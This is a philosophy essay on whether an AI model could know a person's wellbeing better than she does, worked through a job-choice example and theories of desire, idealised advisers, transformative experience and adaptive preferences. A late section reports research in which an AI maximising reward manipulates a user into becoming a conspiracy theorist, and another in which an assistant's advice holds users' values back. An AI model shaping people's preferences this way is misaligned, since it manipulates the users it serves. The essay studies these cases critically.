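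Ruth usually knows best what she wants now, but she could misjudge what would satisfy her wants as a whole. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* lists three such mistakes: being misinformed about the consequences of a choice, giving too little weight to what one will care about later, and neglecting some of what one cares about already. Ruth may not know that the charity has only six months' reserves. She may forget that her pension will matter more to her at seventy, or dismiss her love of timesheets as too silly to count. A model could correct these mistakes with accurate information about what she wants, how strongly she wants it and which job would provide it. The inversion problem makes the strength of her wants especially hard to infer from her behaviour.

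Even a perfect list of Ruth's wants might not show what is good for her. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but wouldn't benefit from it, because they are incompatible in ways she doesn't know about and the marriage would fail. He also imagines that he would benefit from eating pineapple, which he has no desire to try but would love if he did.

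Measuring wellbeing by adding up satisfied desires also causes problems if a choice would change what someone wants. Arneson imagined a pill that would replace a man's love of his spouse, his friends and philosophy with desires that are easier to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that taking such a pill could be worse for him, even if it raised his total satisfaction, because he would rather keep the attachments he has.

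### What a better-informed self would want

The most influential desire theories therefore base wellbeing on idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if she were fully informed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains why this needs careful wording. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so has no wish to look them up.

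Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids the problem by making the informed self an adviser. Applied to Ruth, his test works like this:

1. Imagine a version of Ruth with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited imagination, and no errors in working out how to get what she wants. Call her Ruth-Plus.
2. Ask what Ruth-Plus would want the ordinary Ruth to want, supposing that Ruth-Plus were about to find herself in Ruth's position.
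3. Rank Ruth's options by the answers. The highest-ranked option is the best for her.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would know this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad soon perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants better reflected his interests.

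Railton thinks the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay, where a perfectly informed physicist might give an event a one-in-five chance, but the physicist's judgment doesn't make the chance one in five. So a passing doctor could find out what Lonnie needs without imagining Lonnie-Plus.

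This makes it more plausible, on Railton's theory, that an outsider could know Ruth's interests better than she does. A model could learn how much payroll work the charity has, how secure its funding is and how often people regret such moves. But the facts that determine Ruth's good also include her tastes and her ability to acquire new ones. Working out that nine payslips a month would bore her requires information about both Ruth and the charity.

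Other philosophers give the informed self a larger role. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a view on which things are valuable for a person because their idealised self has certain attitudes towards those things. On this view, learning about the charity would help only in working out those attitudes.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's wants determine her good should correct those wants first. In his analogy, which Sobel discusses, replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right. Similarly, correcting Ruth's wants seems to make sense only if they are a way of finding out about a good that doesn't depend on them.

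Sobel replies with another analogy. Someone testing which ice cream they like best might cleanse their palate between flavours. They do this to learn what each flavour is really like before they react to it, not to find a right answer that is independent of their liking. Information about the charity would likewise let Ruth react to what it is really like. Enoch defended his objection in a later reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

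If Sobel is right, a model can describe the two jobs more accurately than Ruth can, but her informed reaction still determines which is better for her. If Enoch is right and her wants are only evidence of what is good for her, the model might have better evidence than her wants and reach the answer without them.

### Comparing whole lives

Idealised-preference theories face a deeper problem if nobody could know enough to be the adviser. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. His main argument, which *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs, rests on two claims. People can't properly judge some lives without having lived them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. Suppose Ruth-Plus tries out both jobs in one of these ways:

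- She works at the charity for ten years and then at the building firm for ten. She returns to the timesheets as someone used to meeting the people her work helps, so she doesn't learn what staying would have been like for Ruth.
- She forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She has then lived both lives without bias, but remembering the payroll years from her new point of view may be quite unlike living them. The process might even drive her mad.

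The adviser's views could also change over time. Ruth-Plus today might recommend the charity, while Ruth-Plus in five years might recommend staying, and a defender of the theory would need a reason to prefer one recommendation over the other.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion by thinking about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, again uses ice cream to explain it. Choosing peach over licorice doesn't change anyone's tastes, but choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one of "resolute obtuseness" decides which sensibilities a person will develop. Normally, only a sympathetic person can fully appreciate the first life and only an obtuse person the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

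David Velleman had pointed out a related gap in 1988. The same fact can move someone differently depending on whether they read it as a number, hear it in a story or picture it. Ruth might shrug at "a third less pay" but wince at the thought of telling her sister that she can't afford their holiday. Telling Ruth-Plus all the facts wouldn't settle how she should imagine them.

Defenders of idealised preferences can lower the standard. Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't prove a fully informed adviser impossible. He adds that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Stephen Campbell, one of the critics discussed in *Against utilitarianism*, suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do in ordinary life.

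Others reject Sobel's claim that one has to live a life to judge it. Anton Tupa argues that someone could know what a life is like without adopting its point of view. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example where the view from inside a life isn't the better one. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason for anyone to give him some.

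Railton had foreseen part of the difficulty. He allowed that an adviser might find several options equally good. He also suggested approaching full information through small changes in belief, since it is often fairly clear how one new fact would change what someone wants. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him. Railton admitted that this method works only if the order of the changes does not affect the final result. Sobel's argument suggests that the order of experiences often does.

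The objections are strongest for choices such as whether to enter a monastery or raise a large family. Ruth is choosing between two offices, and she could learn a good deal by working at the charity for a week. A week wouldn't show her how ten years there might change what she cares about, but she can notice that one job involves hardly any payroll work without knowing both lives perfectly.

### When the adviser is a stranger

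Even if Ruth-Plus could exist, Ruth might have no reason to care what Ruth-Plus wants. According to Norlin, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Her example is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The adviser has to feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them. But if the person herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

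Railton's test is supposed to reduce this problem, because it asks what the adviser would want for Ruth in Ruth's position. For instance, Ruth-Plus doesn't need more knowledge, but she can still want Ruth to seek it. Railton concedes that the adviser may be unable to set her own desires aside completely. Giving someone that much information may change the psychology it was meant to reveal, much as thinking about a preference can change it.

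*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a more drastic version of the worry, also due to Sobel. An adviser used to a perfect life might see the ordinary person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that the person would be better off dead. That judgment would reflect the gap between the two lives, and might not show that the ordinary life was bad.

Beaulieu (1997) gives a more moderate reply to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among their motives. Suppose Ruth has always wanted to be braver. Advice from a braver Ruth would appeal to something she already cares about, even if the thought of handing in her notice makes her feel sick. If she has no such ideal, Rosati's objection stands, and an outsider who recommends the life of a quite different person needs some other reason to think it would be good for Ruth.

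### A model as the adviser

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks whether an AI could use idealised preferences in practice. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if their preferences were developed in certain ways. The essay points out that a definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method of learning about it only has to be reasonably accurate. So even if Sobel is right that nobody can define Ruth's good by reference to Ruth-Plus, a model might still learn something about her good by imagining a better-informed Ruth.

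The essay's suggested method is a kind of parliament, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate several versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different ways, and let them vote and bargain over the person's choices. For Ruth, these might include one who stays, one who joins the charity and one who stays but volunteers at weekends. This gives a way to combine conflicting views without anyone having to live one life, forget it and live another. But no member could compare all the lives from experience, and if most of the simulated versions went mad, they would hold a majority of the votes.

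Current language models would have a more ordinary problem running such a parliament. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more typical and more sensible than the people they represented. A parliament of such twins could agree confidently because its members all resembled the average office worker, and they might all fail to mention timesheets.

Sobel notes a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want. This complaint applies to a model as much as to Ruth. A model has a better chance of predicting the effect of small corrections, like the one that would change Lonnie's mind about the milk. It could find out that the charity's payroll takes an hour and predict that Ruth would lose interest once she knew. It could then tell her and check the prediction against her reaction, although, given Velleman's point, her reaction might depend on how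 it told her.

Grill, in *Respect for what?*, suggests another limited kind of idealisation. He calls a person's actual preferences "true" if they are informed and coherent. He is asking what we should respect in people rather than what makes their lives go well, but a model could use the same test. It could look in Ruth's messages for wants that don't rest on false beliefs and that fit with her other wants. That would be easier than reconstructing Ruth-Plus, though it would miss things like the pineapple, which she would love but has never wanted.

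So a model could do part of the adviser's job and know better than Ruth on some points, mainly by having facts she lacks and correctly predicting how she would respond to them. The more Ruth-Plus differs from Ruth, the less evidence Ruth's emails provide about what Ruth-Plus would want.

### Being satisfied, and living by one's values

Life satisfaction theories come closest to making Ruth's own verdict decisive. On these theories, her life goes well to the extent that she judges it to be going well overall. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* notes that the idea is popular among social scientists but that philosophers seldom discuss it. It argues that such theories are really a type of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole.

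If Ruth sincerely judges that her life is going well today, a model can't correct her about that by pointing to her salary or her sighs. It could only suggest that she had answered too quickly. She has much less authority about how satisfied she will be after two years at the charity. A model could predict that better if it knew which parts of her life she considers when she judges her life as a whole, and how other people's judgments of their own lives changed after similar moves.

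Sumner thinks wellbeing is authentic happiness, which means that a person's satisfaction with their life must be informed and must rest on values that are really their own. The condition about values is meant to deal with people who are content only because deprivation or pressure has taught them to expect little. Suppose Ruth is happy at the charity but doesn't know that its director is secretly draining the pension fund. A model that had read the accounts would know something about her wellbeing that she didn't, provided it also knew whether finding out would spoil her happiness. On Sumner's theory, a fact matters only if it would change how she feels about her life.

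Valerie Tiberius's theory of value fulfilment concerns a longer stretch of time. On her view, a person's life goes well to the extent that they succeed in living by values that suit them, that are compatible with one another and that they can keep endorsing. To value something in this sense is to care about it in feeling and action as well as in judgment. Ruth may believe that she values a good cause above everything, but if she dreads every meeting about it, the value may not suit her. She may also not realise that the charity's evening events would leave her no time for her mother.

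A model with eleven years of Ruth's messages could have an advantage here, because it could show which of her values have lasted and which repeatedly conflict. It would have more trouble judging what counts as fulfilling them. Ruth may think she already helps others by paying four hundred people correctly, in which case she wouldn't need to join a charity to do so.

### Goods on a list

On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement. If such a theory is true, Ruth's inner life gives her no special evidence of what belongs on the list, and she could be wrong about a good she has never cared about. Perhaps she has always treated lunch with her colleagues as just a break from work, when it was the best part of the job for her.

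The model wouldn't automatically be right either. It would need the correct list and a way to weigh its items, such as a close friendship at the building firm against a greater achievement at the charity. Philosophers have no agreed answer for it to learn. It would also have to know whether the people at the lunches really were Ruth's friends, and she knows things about those lunches that she never put in her emails.

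According to Sobel in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, Sumner's more basic objection to such theories is that they can't explain why wellbeing belongs to a particular person, though Sobel doubts that Sumner has fully made the case. Many philosophers address a similar concern with what they often call the resonance requirement, which says that whatever is good for someone in itself must be able to engage them in some way. Otherwise, Railton says in a passage quoted by Hawkins, we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

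Hawkins explains the requirement with the example of Samia, a newspaper writer. Her friends say that being a writer is good for her in itself. But writing gives Samia no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and doesn't seem important to her. She does it only to make a living. Hawkins thinks it is very hard to believe the friends, even if writing is good for many other people.

In Hawkins's version of the requirement, something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if they respond to it positively then or have a continuing attachment to it. If they are unaware of it, it can be good for them only if they would have responded positively had they known. This limits what an outsider can say about the goods someone already has, but it doesn't require people to recognise a good choice beforehand. Hawkins thinks the best choice can be one that a person doesn't see as good at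 all, especially if it would require them to change a great deal.

A model could therefore be right that Ruth should join the charity even if the idea doesn't appeal to her today. But if the work still meant nothing to her after two years there, the fact that meaningful work is on the list wouldn't make the job good for her in itself. It could be good for her only as a means to something else she responded to, such as a friendship with the director.

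Rosati ties a person's good more closely to what they can care about now. As Norlin describes it, she looks to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. If Ruth had calmed down, read the accounts and still felt nothing for the charity's work, that would count against the model on Rosati's view, but not necessarily on Hawkins's.

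Some philosophers reject the requirement. Sarch (2010) argues that five of Rosati's arguments for it fail. Without the requirement, an outsider could say that something was good for Ruth in itself even if she would never care about it. Samia's case makes that hard to accept, though Hawkins admits that philosophers' intuitions about the requirement differ sharply. If the requirement holds, a model that knew the correct list would still have to predict how Ruth would come to feel about the things on it.

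Under each of these theories, Ruth can be wrong about which job would be better for her, because she can be wrong at least about the future. A model would have an advantage over her only if it had better evidence or drew better conclusions from the evidence.

| Theory | What makes a job good for Ruth | Who has the best evidence | How Ruth could be wrong | What a model would need to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
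| Hedonism | It feels better on balance | Ruth, about how she feels now | Poor forecasts and memories | Her feelings at the time, and reports from similar people |
| Actual desires | It gives her what she wants | Ruth about her wants, often others about the means | False beliefs, neglected wants | Her wants, their strength and what would satisfy them |
| Idealised preferences | Ruth-Plus would want her to want it | Whoever knows the facts and how Ruth would react to them | Missing facts, poor reasoning | Facts she lacks, and her likely reaction |
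| Life satisfaction | She judges her life to be going well | Ruth, about her present verdict | Hasty verdicts, poor forecasts | How she will judge her life later |
| Authentic happiness | She is satisfied, informed and living by her own values | Ruth about her satisfaction, perhaps others about hidden facts | Contentment based on a mistake | The hidden facts, and whether they would matter to her |
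| Value fulfilment | She can live by values that suit her | Ruth, with help from her record | Values that clash or don't suit her | Which values last, and what counts as fulfilling them |
| Objective list | It provides goods such as friendship | Nobody automatically | Overlooking or undervaluing a good | The right list and weights, and what she could respond to |

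## Is there always a fact about what is best for someone?

On any theory of wellbeing, it could turn out that neither job is better for Ruth. This could happen if her preferences depend on how she is asked about them, if the choice would change what she values, or if the two jobs are too different to rank. A model then couldn't know which is better, however much evidence it had, and naming one would be a mistake. A model's advice could also change Ruth, so that its judgment about her comes true only because she heard it.

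### When the answer depends on the question

Consider two bets:

- The safe bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10, worth $9 on average.
- The long shot offers a 10% chance of winning $100, worth $10 on average.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets, one safe and one a long shot, and later price each bet separately. People who had chosen the safe bet often put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments with 261 male students, and later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

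Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $8 and the long shot at $15. If each price is what the bet is worth to them, they prefer the long shot, but their choice implies the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. When they start from $100, they usually don't adjust far enough.

A model that accounted for this effect could predict both answers, and would then have information about the person that they probably lack. It still couldn't determine which bet they prefer unless one question is a better guide than the other. The explanation gives some reason to trust the choice over the price, but choices are also sensitive to wording. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people like a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told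 how many die, though the odds are the same. They conclude that asking people what they prefer helps form the preference.

Something similar could happen with Ruth. If the model asks which job she wants, she may think about the work and say the charity. If it asks what the charity would have to pay her, she will be thinking about money, and may name a figure well above the offer. The model could average the two answers, but the average would be no better supported than either of them.

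This problem mostly affects close decisions. The two bets are worth nearly the same, and if the long shot paid $20 instead of $100, hardly anyone would price it above the safe bet. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that choosing something increases people's liking for it mainly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Ruth's wish to be rid of a toothache is strong and certain, so how the dentist asks shouldn't change her answer.

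### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child in the way they usually try to:

1. They imagine what having a child would be like for them and compare it with staying childless.
2. To choose rationally on this basis, they need at least a rough idea of how good each outcome would be.
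3. Nobody can know what having their own child is like until they have one.
4. They therefore can't give that outcome even a rough value, so neither choice is rational if they make it on this basis.

The third step relies on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul thinks having a first child is a new experience of the same kind, and that looking after a niece or listening to other parents is no substitute. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. It is also personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences.

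Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, shows how this could work with statistics about other parents. In his made-up example, 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. Someone who knows nothing else about how they would react can calculate:

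(0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = −0.8

If staying childless is worth 0 to them, they should narrowly decide against having a child, even though 70% of parents value the experience positively.

Paul accepts that people could decide like this but thinks they would lose something important. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the statistics. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Paul says that people who chose this way would face a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality" and would no longer own their decisions. She also doubts that the statistics are good enough. The studies she cites had mixed results, and a particular person couldn't learn from them whether they would be among the happier parents. She suspects that more data would help only up to a point.

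The complaint about ownership concerns how Sally should decide, and it could be justified even if the forecast were perfectly accurate. As Pettigrew points out, Paul's main argument is about what people can know beforehand. It leaves open whether parenthood has a definite value for Sally that she has yet to discover. If anything, Paul's argument supports using a model. If Sally can learn nothing from imagining parenthood, thousands of parents' reports may be the best evidence anyone has, just as Gilbert's speed daters made better predictions from one stranger's rating than from their own imagination.

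Personal transformation is a bigger threat to the idea that there is always such a fact, because it can leave someone with conflicting values before and after the change. Paul notes that parenthood may look bad by the preferences someone has now and good by the preferences it would give them. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a more awkward case, in which a person would prefer to be single if they married and would prefer to be married if they stayed single. A model could predict all these preferences correctly without being able to determine which life would be better for them.

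Few decisions are like this, but they include some of the largest in a person's life, such as having children or emigrating. Paul also includes choosing a career. Ruth has worked in an office for eleven years, so another office is unlikely to be as new to her as red was to Mary, though the charity's work might gradually change what she cares about. Some effects of parenthood, such as the cost and the lost sleep, are easy to know in advance. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Paul and a colleague are surveying people before and after they have a child, which may make it clearer how transformative parenthood is.

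### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew considers how people should choose when their values will change. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of their values. He explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

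Suppose Ruth used to care mostly about security, is now nearly undecided, and would come to love the charity's work if she went. The ratings and weights are invented. In the bottom row of selves, each Ruth rates the option she took, either staying or moving to the charity.

| | Staying | Charity | Weights favouring the present | Weights favouring the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past Ruth | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
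| Present Ruth | 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Future Ruth | 5 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the weights that favour the present, staying wins:

staying: (0.2 × 8) + (0.6 × 6) + (0.2 × 5) = 6.2

charity: (0.2 × 2) + (0.6 × 5) + (0.2 × 9) = 5.2

With the weights that favour the future, staying scores 5.6 and the charity scores 7.1, so the verdict reverses.

A model could get all six ratings right and still not identify the better job for Ruth, because that depends on the weights. If there is a correct set of weights, it is hard to see how a model could find it in her emails. They might show how much weight she gives her future self, but that isn't necessarily the right amount. Young smokers, for example, give their future selves very little weight. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from one version of Ruth means the same as a 9 from another, but the Ruth who loves her new work may have become more enthusiastic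 about everything.

The weights matter only when the selves disagree. If all of Ruth's selves rated the charity higher, it would rank higher with any weights. Past, present and future selves probably agree about most matters of health, and about wanting to avoid pain for its own sake.

### When neither option is better

Even if Ruth's values never changed and she knew everything about both jobs, she might be unable to rank them. Perhaps neither job is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year from the charity should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't.

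The philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable. On his view, Ruth can rationally take either job, and she settles which by an act of will. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that such options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities illustrates her idea with two friends, one witty but snobbish and the other warm but always late.

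Chang thinks people can settle these choices by committing themselves. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, she notes that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving, and doubts that facts about their psychology fully explain the difference. She explains it by arguing that people can turn a consideration into a reason by an act of will. If Ruth commits herself wholeheartedly to the charity's cause, she may make it true that she has most reason to go. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang describes cases where the choice itself changes the person, rather than an experience that follows the choice, as in Paul's cases.

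On this view, a model might correctly predict that Ruth will commit to the charity before it is a fact that the charity is better for her, just as a pollster can predict who will win an election before anyone has won it. A correct prediction that she will stay may show even less about what is best for her. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* contrasts committing to an option with drifting into it. If Ruth stays only because she never gets round to sending her letter, she has drifted and hasn't given herself any new reason to stay.

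The £100 test doesn't prove that the jobs are on a par, because ignorance would produce the same result. If Ruth could easily misjudge the value of each job by the equivalent of £5,000 a year, another £100 wouldn't sway her even if one job were clearly better. Chang denies that ignorance is what makes hard choices hard, but it is difficult to tell parity from ignorance in a particular case. A model could at least reduce the ignorance. If it found that the charity would run out of money in six months, the choice might stop being hard.

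Many choices of career, friends or home could be hard in Chang's sense even when all the facts are known. A model could still know that both of Ruth's jobs were better for her than a third, such as one with the charity's pay but no work she cared about. Most people wouldn't find Mr Johnson's choice between his toe and his life close, so parity gives Dr Garcia little reason to doubt her judgment.

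### Advice that changes the person

If Ruth hears a model's prediction that she will never leave her job, she may stop looking at other jobs, or she may resign to prove it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, uses the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect what they forecast. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

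In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how people react to an AI that supposedly predicts their choices. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. Yet 41–45% of people took only the second box, compared with 15–26% when they thought a random device had filled it.

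In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds. For some, the "AI" always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the others, that they would take one. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, though its predictions never changed. The players may just have been learning from earlier rounds, since those who kept finding the second box empty had a good reason to take both. But the box was empty because of the prediction, and anyone who saw only the rising accuracy might have thought the AI was getting to know the players.

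An adviser can change what people want as well as what they do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. In the standard model, a fixed reward function scores each action by how much the person wants it. The paper makes the score also depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the AI's actions change that state.

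Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now hates such material and scores it at −100. Seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, showing him the material has these totals:

- after one step: −100
- after two steps: −100 + 100 = 0
- after three steps: −100 + 100 + 100 = +100

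An AI that looks at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob would want the AI never to show him the material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but afterwards he would want it always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by all the preferences a person could come to have. They compare eight goals an AI could pursue and find a problem with each.

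| What the AI tries to satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| The preferences Bob has at each moment | It gains by converting him |
| His final preferences | It may influence him in any way he ends up approving of |
| His initial preferences | It may stop him from changing his mind |
| The preferences he would have had without the AI | It can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him badly |
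| His preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| His preferences at the next step only | It may give him clickbait |
| One "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| All the preferences he could have, compared with the AI doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Satisfying someone's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

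Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every preference Bob could have and how its actions would change them, so better prediction wouldn't remove the problem. The mathematics also wouldn't determine whether to believe the earlier or the later Bob, because the same numbers could describe a good influence. For example, if the AI got Bob to exercise, which he hates now but would come to love, most people would side with the later Bob.

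Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine a less dramatic kind of influence, in which an assistant pulls people back towards the values they used to have. The assistant keeps a picture of the user's values and updates it at a rate λ. Its advice draws the user towards that picture with strength α, while experience draws them towards the values that suit their circumstances with strength w. If those circumstances change at a steady speed v, the gaps settle at:

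user's distance from the values that suit them = v(α + λ) ÷ λw

assistant's error about the user's values = v ÷ λ

With v at 0.002, λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, in line with the paper's simulations, the user's values are 0.04 away from those that suit them if the assistant has no influence. The distance rises to 0.08 when α is 0.1 and to 0.24 when α is 0.5, but the assistant's error about the user is 0.02 in every case. An assistant could therefore hold someone's development back considerably while describing their current values as accurately as an assistant with no influence would. However, Tomašev and colleagues have no data on real users, and they assume that some set of values suits a person's circumstances best, which is part of what is in doubt.

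Kanwal and Tran, who build on Carroll and colleagues' work, accept that AI will influence people and propose limits on how. For example, an AI should pursue a person's wellbeing without creating too much conflict between their short-term wants and their deeper values, and the person should endorse the result at the end. Since the AI may have shaped that endorsement, requiring it depends on other limits that guard against manipulation. Somebody also has to decide how much conflict or regret is acceptable.

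A model's influence could affect anything Ruth discusses with it, and probably matters most where her own views are weak. It might persuade her that she loves fundraising, for example. Its influence matters less where the result doesn't depend on what she thinks, such as whether an infection heals.

The last of Carroll and colleagues' eight goals is too cautious for an everyday assistant, but it helps identify what a model could still know about a person's interests. If an action is better than doing nothing by every set of preferences a person could come to have, it doesn't matter which set counts. Both Bobs would presumably want an abscess treated and a cheaper tariff for the same electricity. Ruth would want to know if the charity's director were draining the pension fund, whichever job she came to prefer.

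## When may an outsider call someone's preferences distorted?

Someone who has never been able to afford a dentist may say that their teeth are fine, even if they have an abscess that nearly everyone would want treated. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a lack of options has shaped it, so that the person wants only what they can get. If an AI disagreed with such a person, it might be right about their interests, or it might be failing to account for how they live.

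The standard illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used it to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox away from the grapes doesn't make him worse off, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him.

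The economist Amartya Sen found an example in a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), 48.5% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent" but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows were more often malnourished. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction than their situation warrants. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum adds that the men may have complained more than usual because they were used to having someone look after them.

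Nussbaum describes several similar cases from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were never promoted. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. She thought this was just the way things were. In a desert village in Andhra Pradesh, women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they began to demand clean water and electricity, and they wouldn't have chosen to go back to their old way of life.

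### Three tests

Elster's test concerns how a preference arose. As Nussbaum explains it, a preference is adaptive if someone wanted a thing, found it out of reach and then stopped wanting it, through a process they neither chose nor noticed. A person who deliberately learns to like what they can get doesn't have an adaptive preference in this sense. Elster also rules out adaptation when someone wants a thing and is free either to have it or to do without it, because necessity can't then have shaped the want.

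Nussbaum objects that this test counts too many preferences as distorted. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and she gave up her own childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world. Such changes can follow the fox's pattern, yet people are often better off for them. She thinks Jayamma's attitude is troubling because Jayamma accepted less than people have a right to. Her own test is whether a preference leaves someone without a central capability, meaning something that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished, safe from violence and able to seek work on equal terms.

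The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, also bases her definition on wellbeing, partly because describing deprived people as lacking autonomy makes it easy to discount what they say. She accepts that cultures differ about what a good life is, and assumes that people generally want to flourish. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones.

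The three tests give different answers about Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay.

| Test | What one would need to know | Is her preference adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Whether she once wanted equal pay and stopped because she couldn't get it | Probably not, as she seems never to have expected it |
| Nussbaum | Whether she lacks a central capability | Yes |
| Khader | Whether low pay keeps her from basic flourishing, and whether she would want equal pay if she could have it | Probably, but this depends on a forecast |

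Elster's test misses people who have known nothing else, and Nussbaum thinks most of the interesting cases among women are like this. Her own test works only if the list of capabilities is right. Khader's test requires a prediction about conditions Jayamma has never lived in. The women in Andhra Pradesh did change their minds, which gives the prediction some support, but they had been through a programme designed to change their minds, which is not quite the same as living in better conditions.

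### Sensible choices among bad options

A preference can fit the fox's pattern and still be rational. On one view, whether it is distorted depends on the person's own appraisal of it. Someone who knows they gave up singing because they weren't good enough, and is glad on reflection that they became a teacher, has nothing to correct. This view works less well for Jayamma, who might endorse her low pay on reflection if she had never heard anyone question it. For her endorsement to count, she would need some information about the alternatives, but requiring full information would bring back the problems with Ruth-Plus.

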